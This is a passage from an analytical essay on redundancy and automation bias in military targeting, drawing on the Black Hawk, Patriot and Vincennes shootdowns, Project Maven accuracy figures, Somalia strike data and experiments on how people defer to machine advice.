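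A staff could hide the label in some cases until each reviewer has recorded their own. It could also run exercises to estimate c instead of guessing it, though this would take some labor. The staff would plant known errors in files and count how often two reviewers miss the same one. If each reviewer misses 30 percent of the errors and their misses are independent, about 9 percent should get past both. If 20 percent do, c is a little over 0.5.

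### More checks, less safety

Adding a check can make a system more dangerous. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which deals with proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An extra guard may be an insider who helps thieves. Guards may also be less alert when they know others are on watch, which Sagan calls social shirking. And managers who feel safer may take more risks, so that the organization does more and offsets the extra protection.

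All of this has close equivalents in a targeting chain. An extra data feed can add false reports to the picture everyone uses. A lawyer may leave checking the building's location to the analyst, while the analyst counts on the lawyer to ask about anything odd. A commander with more reviewers may send them more nominations. Shirking alone can cancel the gain from adding a reviewer. If a fourth reviewer leads all four to relax until each misses half the errors, 2.5 of the 40 errors survive even when c is zero, compared with 1.1 for three careful reviewers.

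Sagan warns about how people respond to redundancy, but redundancy can still be useful. The third line on the *Palau*'s chart was redundant, and it worked because it came from another landmark and the plotter had to look at it.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected the Kurdish population, and the helicopters were carrying officials of the same operation. An AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and a team of controllers, was watching over both. Scott Snook, then an Army officer, reconstructed the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Several checks could each have prevented it:

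| Check | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Flight schedule | The fighter pilots' schedule gave no times for the helicopters, and the pilots expected to be the first aircraft in the zone. |
| Radar controllers | The AWACS crew had talked to the helicopters and labeled them friendly. The labels later disappeared from the screens after the helicopters flew in among mountains. When the lead pilot reported a contact, a controller saw nothing there, and nobody mentioned the helicopters. |
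| Coded identification signals | The fighters queried the helicopters in two modes. In one, the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone. In the other, the lead pilot got a brief friendly reply and then none. Investigators never settled why. |
| Radio | The helicopters were on the frequency for flights en route, and the fighters were on the one for the zone, so the crews could not hear each other. |
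| Lead pilot's visual check | The lead pilot flew past at high speed and took the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks resembled a Hind's stub wings. |
| Second pilot's visual check | The second pilot reported seeing two helicopters without having identified them. The lead pilot took this as confirmation. |
| Senior officers on the AWACS | Officers who could have stopped the attack did not intervene. |

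The checks gave less protection than the same number of independent checks would have. The missing times, the wrong code and the separate radio frequencies all reflected the Army helicopters' weak connection to the Air Force's flying program. The pilots' visual checks shared a different cause of error. Neither pilot expected friendly helicopters, and the failed signals made friendly helicopters seem even less likely. The brief reply to the coded query is the failure most likely to have been independent.

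Snook calls the background to this "practical drift." Over nearly three years, each unit adjusted the written rules to suit its daily work, in ways that made sense to the people making the changes. But each unit still assumed that the others were following the rules as written. That worked until a day when the units depended on each other.

The controllers' behavior also fits Sagan's account of shirking. Different controllers handled flights en route and flights in the zone, so each could easily assume that someone else was tracking the helicopters. The crew had labeled the helicopters correctly on the same screens earlier that morning. A machine that merges data for a targeting staff could lose a correct label in the same way.

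The second pilot's report is the most relevant to AI. The pilot reported seeing two helicopters, but the listener took this as agreement that they were Hinds. Similarly, an analyst might confirm that a yellow box on Maven's screen contains a truck, and the next reader might take the confirmation to cover the whole building.

### Maven against human analysts

Supporters of military AI argue that it will catch errors that people miss. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports two such claims from members of the Maven team. One blamed delays to the project for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the American withdrawal. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, said that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot." Nobody used the software in either event, so neither claim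 can be checked against a result.

The earliest published figures on recognition accuracy conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its first combat trials, in the Middle East in late 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson's book as putting the first generation of models below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later it sometimes helped them, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

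By 2024, tests showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which cites these figures, also reports that the training data was weighted toward desert settings and that Maven's success rate fell elsewhere.

These numbers describe older models. Computer vision has improved a great deal since, and Maven's staff have retrained their models many times. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts how staff had models retrained overnight in 2022 because the models had not been ready for Ukraine's snow and tanks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its Maven models can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy." It has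 also set formal evaluation criteria and, as of 2025, had accredited two models, MeriTalk reported. But no newer comparison with human analysts appears to be public. Manson told Bateman that an informed debate would need concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where commanders have decided not to rely on it.

Even a weaker observer can help if it misses different things. Kraus describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. We can estimate the possible benefit by treating the 2024 figures as the chance of finding an object and assuming that the misses are independent. If analysts and software both search the whole image and staff follow up whatever either finds, they miss 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6 percent of objects, finding about 94 percent. If the same analysts look only inside the boxes that the software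 draws, they find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50 percent.

Following up everything that either check finds will turn up more real objects, but also more false detections. If staff worry mainly about wrong nominations, they should require both checks to agree and accept that they will lose some real targets.

A detection can be correct even when the target is wrong. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the people inside as a farm worker named Barakat and two friends, who were on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and tore off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If this account is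 right, Maven found a vehicle, as it was designed to do, and an accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success, even though the software could not identify the people inside.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn*, published on November 18, 2026 by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, together with the news outlet The Intercept, looks for the effect of AI in the record of actual strikes. Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the results:

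| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The rise in the rate to 0.52 accounts for the other 19 deaths. The share of strikes with reported harm also rose, but one in seven of 64 is only about nine strikes, and a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

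Counts of civilian deaths in Somalia also depend heavily on who counts them. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that Airwars graded as fairly supported or that US forces confirmed. US forces confirmed five deaths. The two periods in Shabibi's comparison add up to at least 104 deaths, more than the lower end of Airwars' range for the whole campaign, so the comparison probably includes later revisions or reports with weaker support. This discrepancy matters less for a comparison over time if Airwars applied the same standard throughout, though better local reporting in later years could make deaths appear to rise.

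Looser rules could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike, with or without Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities," which removed the earlier requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Intercept (2025) later wrote that attacks in Somalia tripled after the administration relaxed its targeting principles, and did not attribute the increase to AI. Bot Mutiny lists two further changes from Shabibi's article: officers lower down the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

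The dates don't separate these explanations. The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so they applied to some strikes in the "before" period and to nearly all of the "after" period. According to Kraus, the operators who received Maven in Somalia disconnected it at first, so some strikes in the "after" period may have had nothing to do with the software, which further weakens the comparison.

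Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who say it did, but the comparison could not have detected a moderate improvement. If Maven had prevented one bad strike in ten while the looser rules doubled the number of strikes, the totals would still have gone up.

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven helps deter wars and, if one breaks out, protect civilians. The reply included no error rates or figures for Somalia. Bot Mutiny notes that the article includes no response from the Pentagon.

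A better test would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. It would also count the nominations that reviewers rejected, because casualty lists don't show errors caught before a strike. The records needed to tell which strikes used AI may not exist in usable form. When Airwars asked US Central Command about a strike that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman, the command first said there was no indication that AI was involved. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among 85 that an official had described as using AI.

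## When people defer to a machine's advice

A reviewer who accepts the software's label without looking at the image adds no independent check, however accurate the label is. Deferring means accepting a conclusion because of its source. An analyst who labels the warehouse image "truck" because the software did has deferred, while one who studies the image with the label hidden and also sees a truck has agreed. Both click the same button, so a log of clicks can't show whether an analyst deferred or agreed.

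Deference also differs from trust and obedience. Trust is an expectation that the software will usually be right, and an analyst who trusts it can still check its work. Obedience means following an instruction whatever one believes. If a standing order requires staff to nominate everything the software scores above 80, an analyst who nominates a building under that order while thinking it is a grain store is obeying the order without deferring to the software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) make a similar distinction in *What is Human in Judgment*, arguing that when procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions high in the organization and not from a bias in the operator.

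Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice despite having better evidence available, as when an analyst accepts the label "ammunition store" although the grain merchant's phone calls are in the same folder. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a family's house beside the warehouse. Complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works, can lead to either error. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's output even when the machine is known to be the more reliable source. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example.

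A person can follow a machine's wrong advice without being biased. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, someone who always follows it will be wrong in one case out of ten, but may have no better policy.

### When deferring is reasonable

Suppose a machine and a person each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building holds ammunition. The machine is right 90 percent of the time and the person 80 percent, and their errors are independent. Multiplying the chances gives four outcomes:

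| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72% | 18% |
| Machine wrong | 8% | 2% |

The person and the machine disagree in 26 percent of cases, and the machine is right in 18 of those 26, or 69 percent. A person who knows nothing more about a disagreement should therefore defer to the machine. But always deferring limits accuracy to 90 percent, because in 8 percent of all cases only the person is right. Someone who always knew which to believe would reach 98 percent.

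To do better than 90 percent, the person needs some sign of when to overrule the machine. When only one of them is right, the odds are 18 to 8, or 2.25 to 1, that it is the machine. Overruling it therefore makes sense only on evidence that is more than 2.25 times as likely to appear when the person is right as when the machine is. Suppose an analyst handles 1,000 cases and overrules the software only when the image is sharp and the object familiar. If this corrects 50 of the 80 cases in which only the analyst was right, but introduces errors in 20 of the 180 in which only the software was right, accuracy rises to 93 percent. Overruling the software in a random half of disagreements would lower accuracy to 85 percent. Telling staff to be more skeptical can therefore do harm if they aren't also told which cases call for skepticism.

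When the person and the machine make the same mistakes, the person can correct fewer of the machine's errors. If good camouflage fools both, so that both are wrong in 6 percent of cases instead of 2, the person alone is right in only 4 percent. A more accurate machine also leaves the person fewer errors to correct. If it is 98 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the person's, it is right in 92 percent of disagreements, and the person alone is right in fewer than 2 percent of all cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is partly a sensible use of attention, but it also means that people will be least ready for mistakes when they use the best systems.

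The 69 percent figure assumes that ammunition stores and grain stores are equally common. Suppose instead that only one in five of these buildings holds ammunition, and that the machine and the analyst are as accurate as before on both kinds of store. If the machine classifies a building as an ammunition store and the analyst judges it a grain store, the chance that the machine is right falls to 36 percent, so the analyst's judgment should prevail.

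The harm each mistake would do also matters. Even if the machine is 69 percent likely to be right, a strike would have a 31 percent chance of hitting a grain store. Staff can think the machine is probably right and still wait for someone to check again before acting.

An approver who sees only a one-line summary of the case has no evidence to check the machine's advice against, and so can only defer to it on the facts.

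### Pilots and a false engine fire

Much of the early experimental evidence on automation bias comes from cockpit simulations in the 1990s. The automated aids were simple alerting systems, far less capable than current AI, so the experiments are useful mainly as evidence about human behavior.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the flights, which ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters reminded them that a real engine fire would come with five other indicators. In flight, the alerting system displayed a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterward, the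 same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots knew the right rule and had the means to apply it, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the error. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but that may only mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

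The false-fire trial had no comparison group without the alerting system. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran an experiment with such a group and reported it to NASA. *Automation* describes how 80 students performed simplified flying tasks on a computer, including watching gauges and a map and pressing the right button when something happened. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Those students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

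| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where it failed, so overall performance improved. That is a good result if all events matter equally, but not if the aid fails on the cases that matter most. A targeting staff could not tell from overall accuracy which of these was true of its own aid.

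The students estimated that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Those who made more errors were more likely to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

Skitka then tested whether people see contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. Seventy students read about an aircraft in trouble. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. Students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer, though some favored it and others favored the gauges. Skitka concludes that errors of commission come mainly from failing to check other sources. A written scenario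 can't reproduce the pressure of flying, but the bias largely disappeared when students were given both readings and didn't have to look for them.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people of good character and well-trained judgment can use systems whose workings they don't understand. In their example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviews the video, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy. They accept that a person placed in the process may be unable to intervene, and name automation bias as one reason. The pilots in the cockpit trials were well trained and had the evidence on the panel in front of them, but they acted before consulting it. A reviewer who likewise acted on the software's flag before watching the video would not catch the error.

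A designer can make conflicting evidence easier to notice by putting it next to the label, with the date and reliability of each source. Noticing conflicts between sources is a large part of flying a modern aircraft. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) attributes many, if not most, errors of judgment in electronic cockpits to a failure to notice that one display doesn't fit the others. In one example, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, France. Its pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the mode they were using, "-33" produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

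Mosier's argument depends on cockpit instruments being almost perfectly reliable, so that when they agree, they are nearly always right. Targeting staff can't rely on agreement in the same way, because one stale record can put the same error in all their sources, leaving no conflict to notice.

### Adding a second person

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether a partner helps. They gave the same flying tasks to 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays while working through multiplication problems that stood in for a copilot's other duties.

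Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31 percent. Two independent monitors who each missed 31 percent would together miss only about 10 percent. Whatever distracted or reassured one member of a pair seems to have affected the other too.

The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students who heard only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students who heard that they must verify them followed 3.31, but the difference was not statistically significant. A third group learned about automation bias itself, including the two kinds of error and how to prevent them, and followed 2.59. That is a real improvement, but these students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each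 instruction on the screen made no difference.

No form of training reduced errors of omission. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the aid misses an event, nothing on its display prompts them to look elsewhere.

The participants were students, and a copilot with no arithmetic to do might have caught more. But reviewers on a targeting staff also have other work.

### West Point cadets and the public

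Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited from West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, took part. For comparison, the researchers used a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, selecting the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

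Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly obscured images with a limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst," which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

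| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice, from the summary statistics | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer after advice, from the comparison of advisers | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| – after advice from AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| – after advice from a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| – when the adviser had extensive testing | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| – when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
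| Changed to a wrong answer from AI, easier images | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, estimated for wrong advice only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

A switching rate counts every change of answer, including changes for the better, so it measures willingness to revise, not bias. Kahn and colleagues don't explain why one overall rate is about twice the other. In both cases, cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as the public.

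The bottom two rows come closer to measuring automation bias. They cover only the easier images, where participants could check every feature themselves. The 9.0 and 3.9 percent appear to be shares of all such rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The last row comes from a statistical model of the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It is the better measure of how often bad advice misled people, which was nearly one time in five for the public and one in twelve for the cadets.

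The corresponding figures for algorithm aversion are hard to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct advice in 45.1 percent of the public's rounds and 44.4 percent of the cadets', and conclude that both groups resisted good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. But if about half of the public's 1,592 rounds came with correct advice, the 718 supposed rejections would make up nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, people had probably already given the correct answer, so by keeping it they were agreeing with the machine.

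The public also had more reason than the cadets to take advice. In practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 77 percent for the cadets. People who are guessing can sensibly rely on an adviser that might know more. This probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the groups, which remained after the adjustment for practice scores.

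Cadets hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers, but they switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The public paid almost no attention to testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behavior as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible in a force whose labels were accurate. But in the experiment, advisers labeled as well tested were wrong as often as the others, so the label did not indicate better advice. Officers who respond to the words "extensively tested" will depend on whoever decides what counts as testing, and on whether the tests covered the terrain they face.

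It is unclear how far the results apply to a working targeting staff. The participants were cadets, not experienced officers. They judged still images with one adviser and no colleagues to consult, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The design could not detect errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three years between the surveys don't undermine the comparison, because identifying an airplane's shape requires no knowledge of technology. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and people who have seen chatbots make things up may treat any AI's advice differently. The cadets also knew more about AI and came from a single country, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of West Point's training.

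### Who answers first

People in the West Point experiment committed themselves before they saw any advice, whereas the Maven screen shown in public demonstrations presents its yellow boxes first. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found that this order can matter. In their study of airline flight planners, those who saw the computer propose a poor route early on were more likely to choose it than those who had worked out a route for themselves. An early proposal can shape which alternatives people consider and how they judge them, so showing the evidence afterward may not undo its effect.

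When the person answers first, the staff also get a record that separates agreement from deference. In the 90 and 80 percent example, the two agree in 74 percent of cases and are right in 72 of those 74, or 97 percent of the time. Almost all the machine's errors that a person can catch are in the other 26 percent, so the staff can send those cases to a third reviewer and spend less time on the rest. If the person sees the machine's answer first and adopts it, the errors remain, but the record has no disagreements to help the staff find them.

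However, people may cling to their first answer. Someone who never switches stays at 80 percent accuracy, ten points below the machine alone. Answering first also takes time. At 5,000 nominations a day, the capacity reported for Maven with language models, a 26 percent disagreement rate would leave 1,300 to settle. A staff might reserve the procedure for the nominations where a mistake would kill the most people, plus a random sample of the others to measure how often the software is wrong.

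Asking for a person's answer first does nothing to prevent errors of omission if the software has already chosen which buildings the person will see. To catch those errors, someone has to search part of the area without any boxes on the screen.

Kahn and colleagues did not vary the order, so we can't tell from their study how much it contributed to the cadets' good results. Skitka's students received the aid's instruction before they responded and followed 65 percent of the wrong ones, far more than either group in the West Point comparison. But the students were also flying and watching gauges, while the cadets had one picture to look at, so the order may not account for the whole difference.

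### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defense system's computers identify objects on radar and display the results to the crew as icons. The system also identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals with them, according to MIT Technology Review. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On the night of March 22, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defense. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In another incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

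The Patriot system also appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The two allied aircraft it shot down therefore made up 18 percent of its eleven engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure in its review of the crews' performance and calls it unacceptable.

The British government's report on the Tornado blamed a failure to identify the aircraft as friendly, against a background of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions." The Register (2004), which quotes the report, adds that the crew lacked equipment that could have helped them recognize the Tornado. The troops' inexperience and reliance on technology sound like automation bias, but the missing equipment makes their deference easier to defend. They had an icon indicating an incoming missile,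 no friendly signal, and no other instrument to check the icon against, whereas the pilots in the false-fire trial had five other indicators to consult.

Training had also left the crews poorly prepared to doubt the icon. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The sky over Kuwait and Iraq held far more allied aircraft than Iraqi missiles, so even if the classifier was fairly accurate, a large share of its alarms could be false. An officer who kept that in mind would have had some reason to hesitate, even without a second instrument.

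The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the shootdowns. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The board also criticized the identification systems' performance and the military's inability to combine the Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board wrote that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

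John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience in Army air defense, led the Army's internal work on the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever formal authority the crew has. To give operators a greater role in practice, as the board recommended, the Army would therefore have had to train officers on aircraft as thoroughly as on missiles, and connect the battery to other sensors so that its crew had something to compare with the icon.

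## How naval and cockpit teams challenge and back each other up

A person who notices that a machine or a colleague is wrong still has to act on it. Challenge means telling a colleague or superior that they are wrong, as when a copilot tells the captain that the aircraft is too low. Backup means noticing another person's lapse and covering it, as when a copilot answers a radio call that the busy captain missed.

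Backup and challenge both depend on someone noticing the error, but a challenger also needs the nerve to speak, a way to be heard and a listener willing to reconsider. In a targeting chain, an analyst who spots a mistyped coordinate in a colleague's file can correct it without discussion, although the colleague may repeat the mistake if nobody mentions it. Nobody can quietly correct the approver's decision, so if the approver is about to order a strike on a grain store, someone has to tell them what the target is.

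### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had left 27 minutes late on a scheduled flight to Dubai and was climbing out of Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with airlines. The cruiser's crew, who were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

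The ship's Aegis combat system used radar and computers to track aircraft and show them to a team in a darkened room, the combat information center. Because Aegis also recorded its data, Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, could compare what the system held with what the crew said:

| Minutes after detection | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
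|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian identification code | An operator marked the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy." |
| 3 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only the civilian code | A supervisor announced a military code and a possible F-14. Another crew member tagged the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen. |
| 4 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. One officer said it might be an airliner. |
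| 5 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | Captain Will Rogers held fire. An operator reported a descent. |
| 6 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | The tactical information coordinator, who kept the team informed about aircraft, began to call out updates at every opening, soon including a falling altitude. |
| 7 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | Rogers had ordered the launch, and the missiles left the ship. |

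The false military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The supervisor's equipment accepted replies only from a chosen area, and that area did not follow the aircraft automatically. The supervisor set the area as the airliner left Bandar Abbas and did not move it for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at the airport could have replied, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship.

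According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating the ship's air defense also tried to rule out an airliner by having a sailor check the flight schedule, and the sailor reported no matching flight. The room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the flight was late.

The officer who suggested an airliner had watched the aircraft climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, and jumped up to tell Rogers and the senior air-warfare officer, "possible COMAIR," meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. In Fogarty's account, the officer gave the conclusion without the evidence and did not ask anyone to check anything. A fuller challenge would have been "It's climbing and sending a civilian code. Can someone confirm its altitude?"

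Between the second and fifth minutes, the crew's radio operators correctly read out the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet as they warned it to stay away. They broadcast those warnings on distress frequencies, while the reports of a descent went over the ship's internal circuits, which were so busy that people struggled to speak on them.

Investigators never established why the coordinator reported a descent. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator misread the display, or called out falling distances that others took for altitudes. The crew may also have confused two aircraft. Aegis had first numbered the airliner 4474. By the fifth minute that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, and a crew member briefly called up that number. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. The similar speeds may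 be a coincidence, and Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link through which ships shared their tracks.

The senior air-warfare officer could have caught the error by glancing at the console readout, but relayed the reported descent to Rogers as fact. The officer later testified about the people making the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers had moved this officer, the ship's best in air defense, to the seat beside the captain's and given the officer's previous post to someone less experienced. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that the change had in effect removed a double check. The coordinator considered the replacement weak, took over the lead, and was reportedly yelling by the end.

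The Sides, a smaller American warship about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its operators judged it to be a flight carrying pilgrims and recalled telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides also decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to another one. The published timeline, from which censors removed many entries, doesn't mention anyone passing these independent judgments to the Vincennes before it fired.

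### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. Some evidence supports this. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information, and the senior air-warfare officer admitted reacting to people he trusted rather than to data.

Aegis never concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, so the crew could not have rejected that conclusion. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type" of aircraft. The misleading military code reached the supervisor through a machine. Once a crew member had tagged the track, the large screen showed an F-14, so someone who trusted the screen completely would have believed the mistake.

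Aegis had the correct altitude, but the large screens could not show it. Rogers had his own display set to the gunboats and relied on others to read the numbers. There is no evidence that he saw the correct altitude, so we cannot say he rejected it. The coordinator and the air-warfare officer had it on their consoles, so the display design does not fully excuse the error. The evidence best fits a joint failure in which the displays made the correct altitude easy to miss and the team reported a wrong one aloud instead.

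It is less certain that a correct altitude report would have saved the aircraft. Crowe thought the false reports probably weren't decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal." Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, so it seems plausible that a clear report of a climb would have led him to wait a little longer.

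### The Navy's research on teams under stress

After the shootdown, the Office of Naval Research funded a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. It ran through the 1990s and put naval officers in simulated combat information centers, where they had to assess many ambiguous aircraft quickly.

Other experienced officers using ordinary equipment made mistakes like those of the Vincennes crew, according to *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996). They mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout an exercise, whatever information arrived later.

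An analysis of how officers assessed a situation found that 87 percent of their exchanges of information involved matching events to a familiar pattern, while 12 percent involved working out a new explanation. Matching is fast and usually works, but officers can match a late airliner from a military airfield to the wrong pattern.

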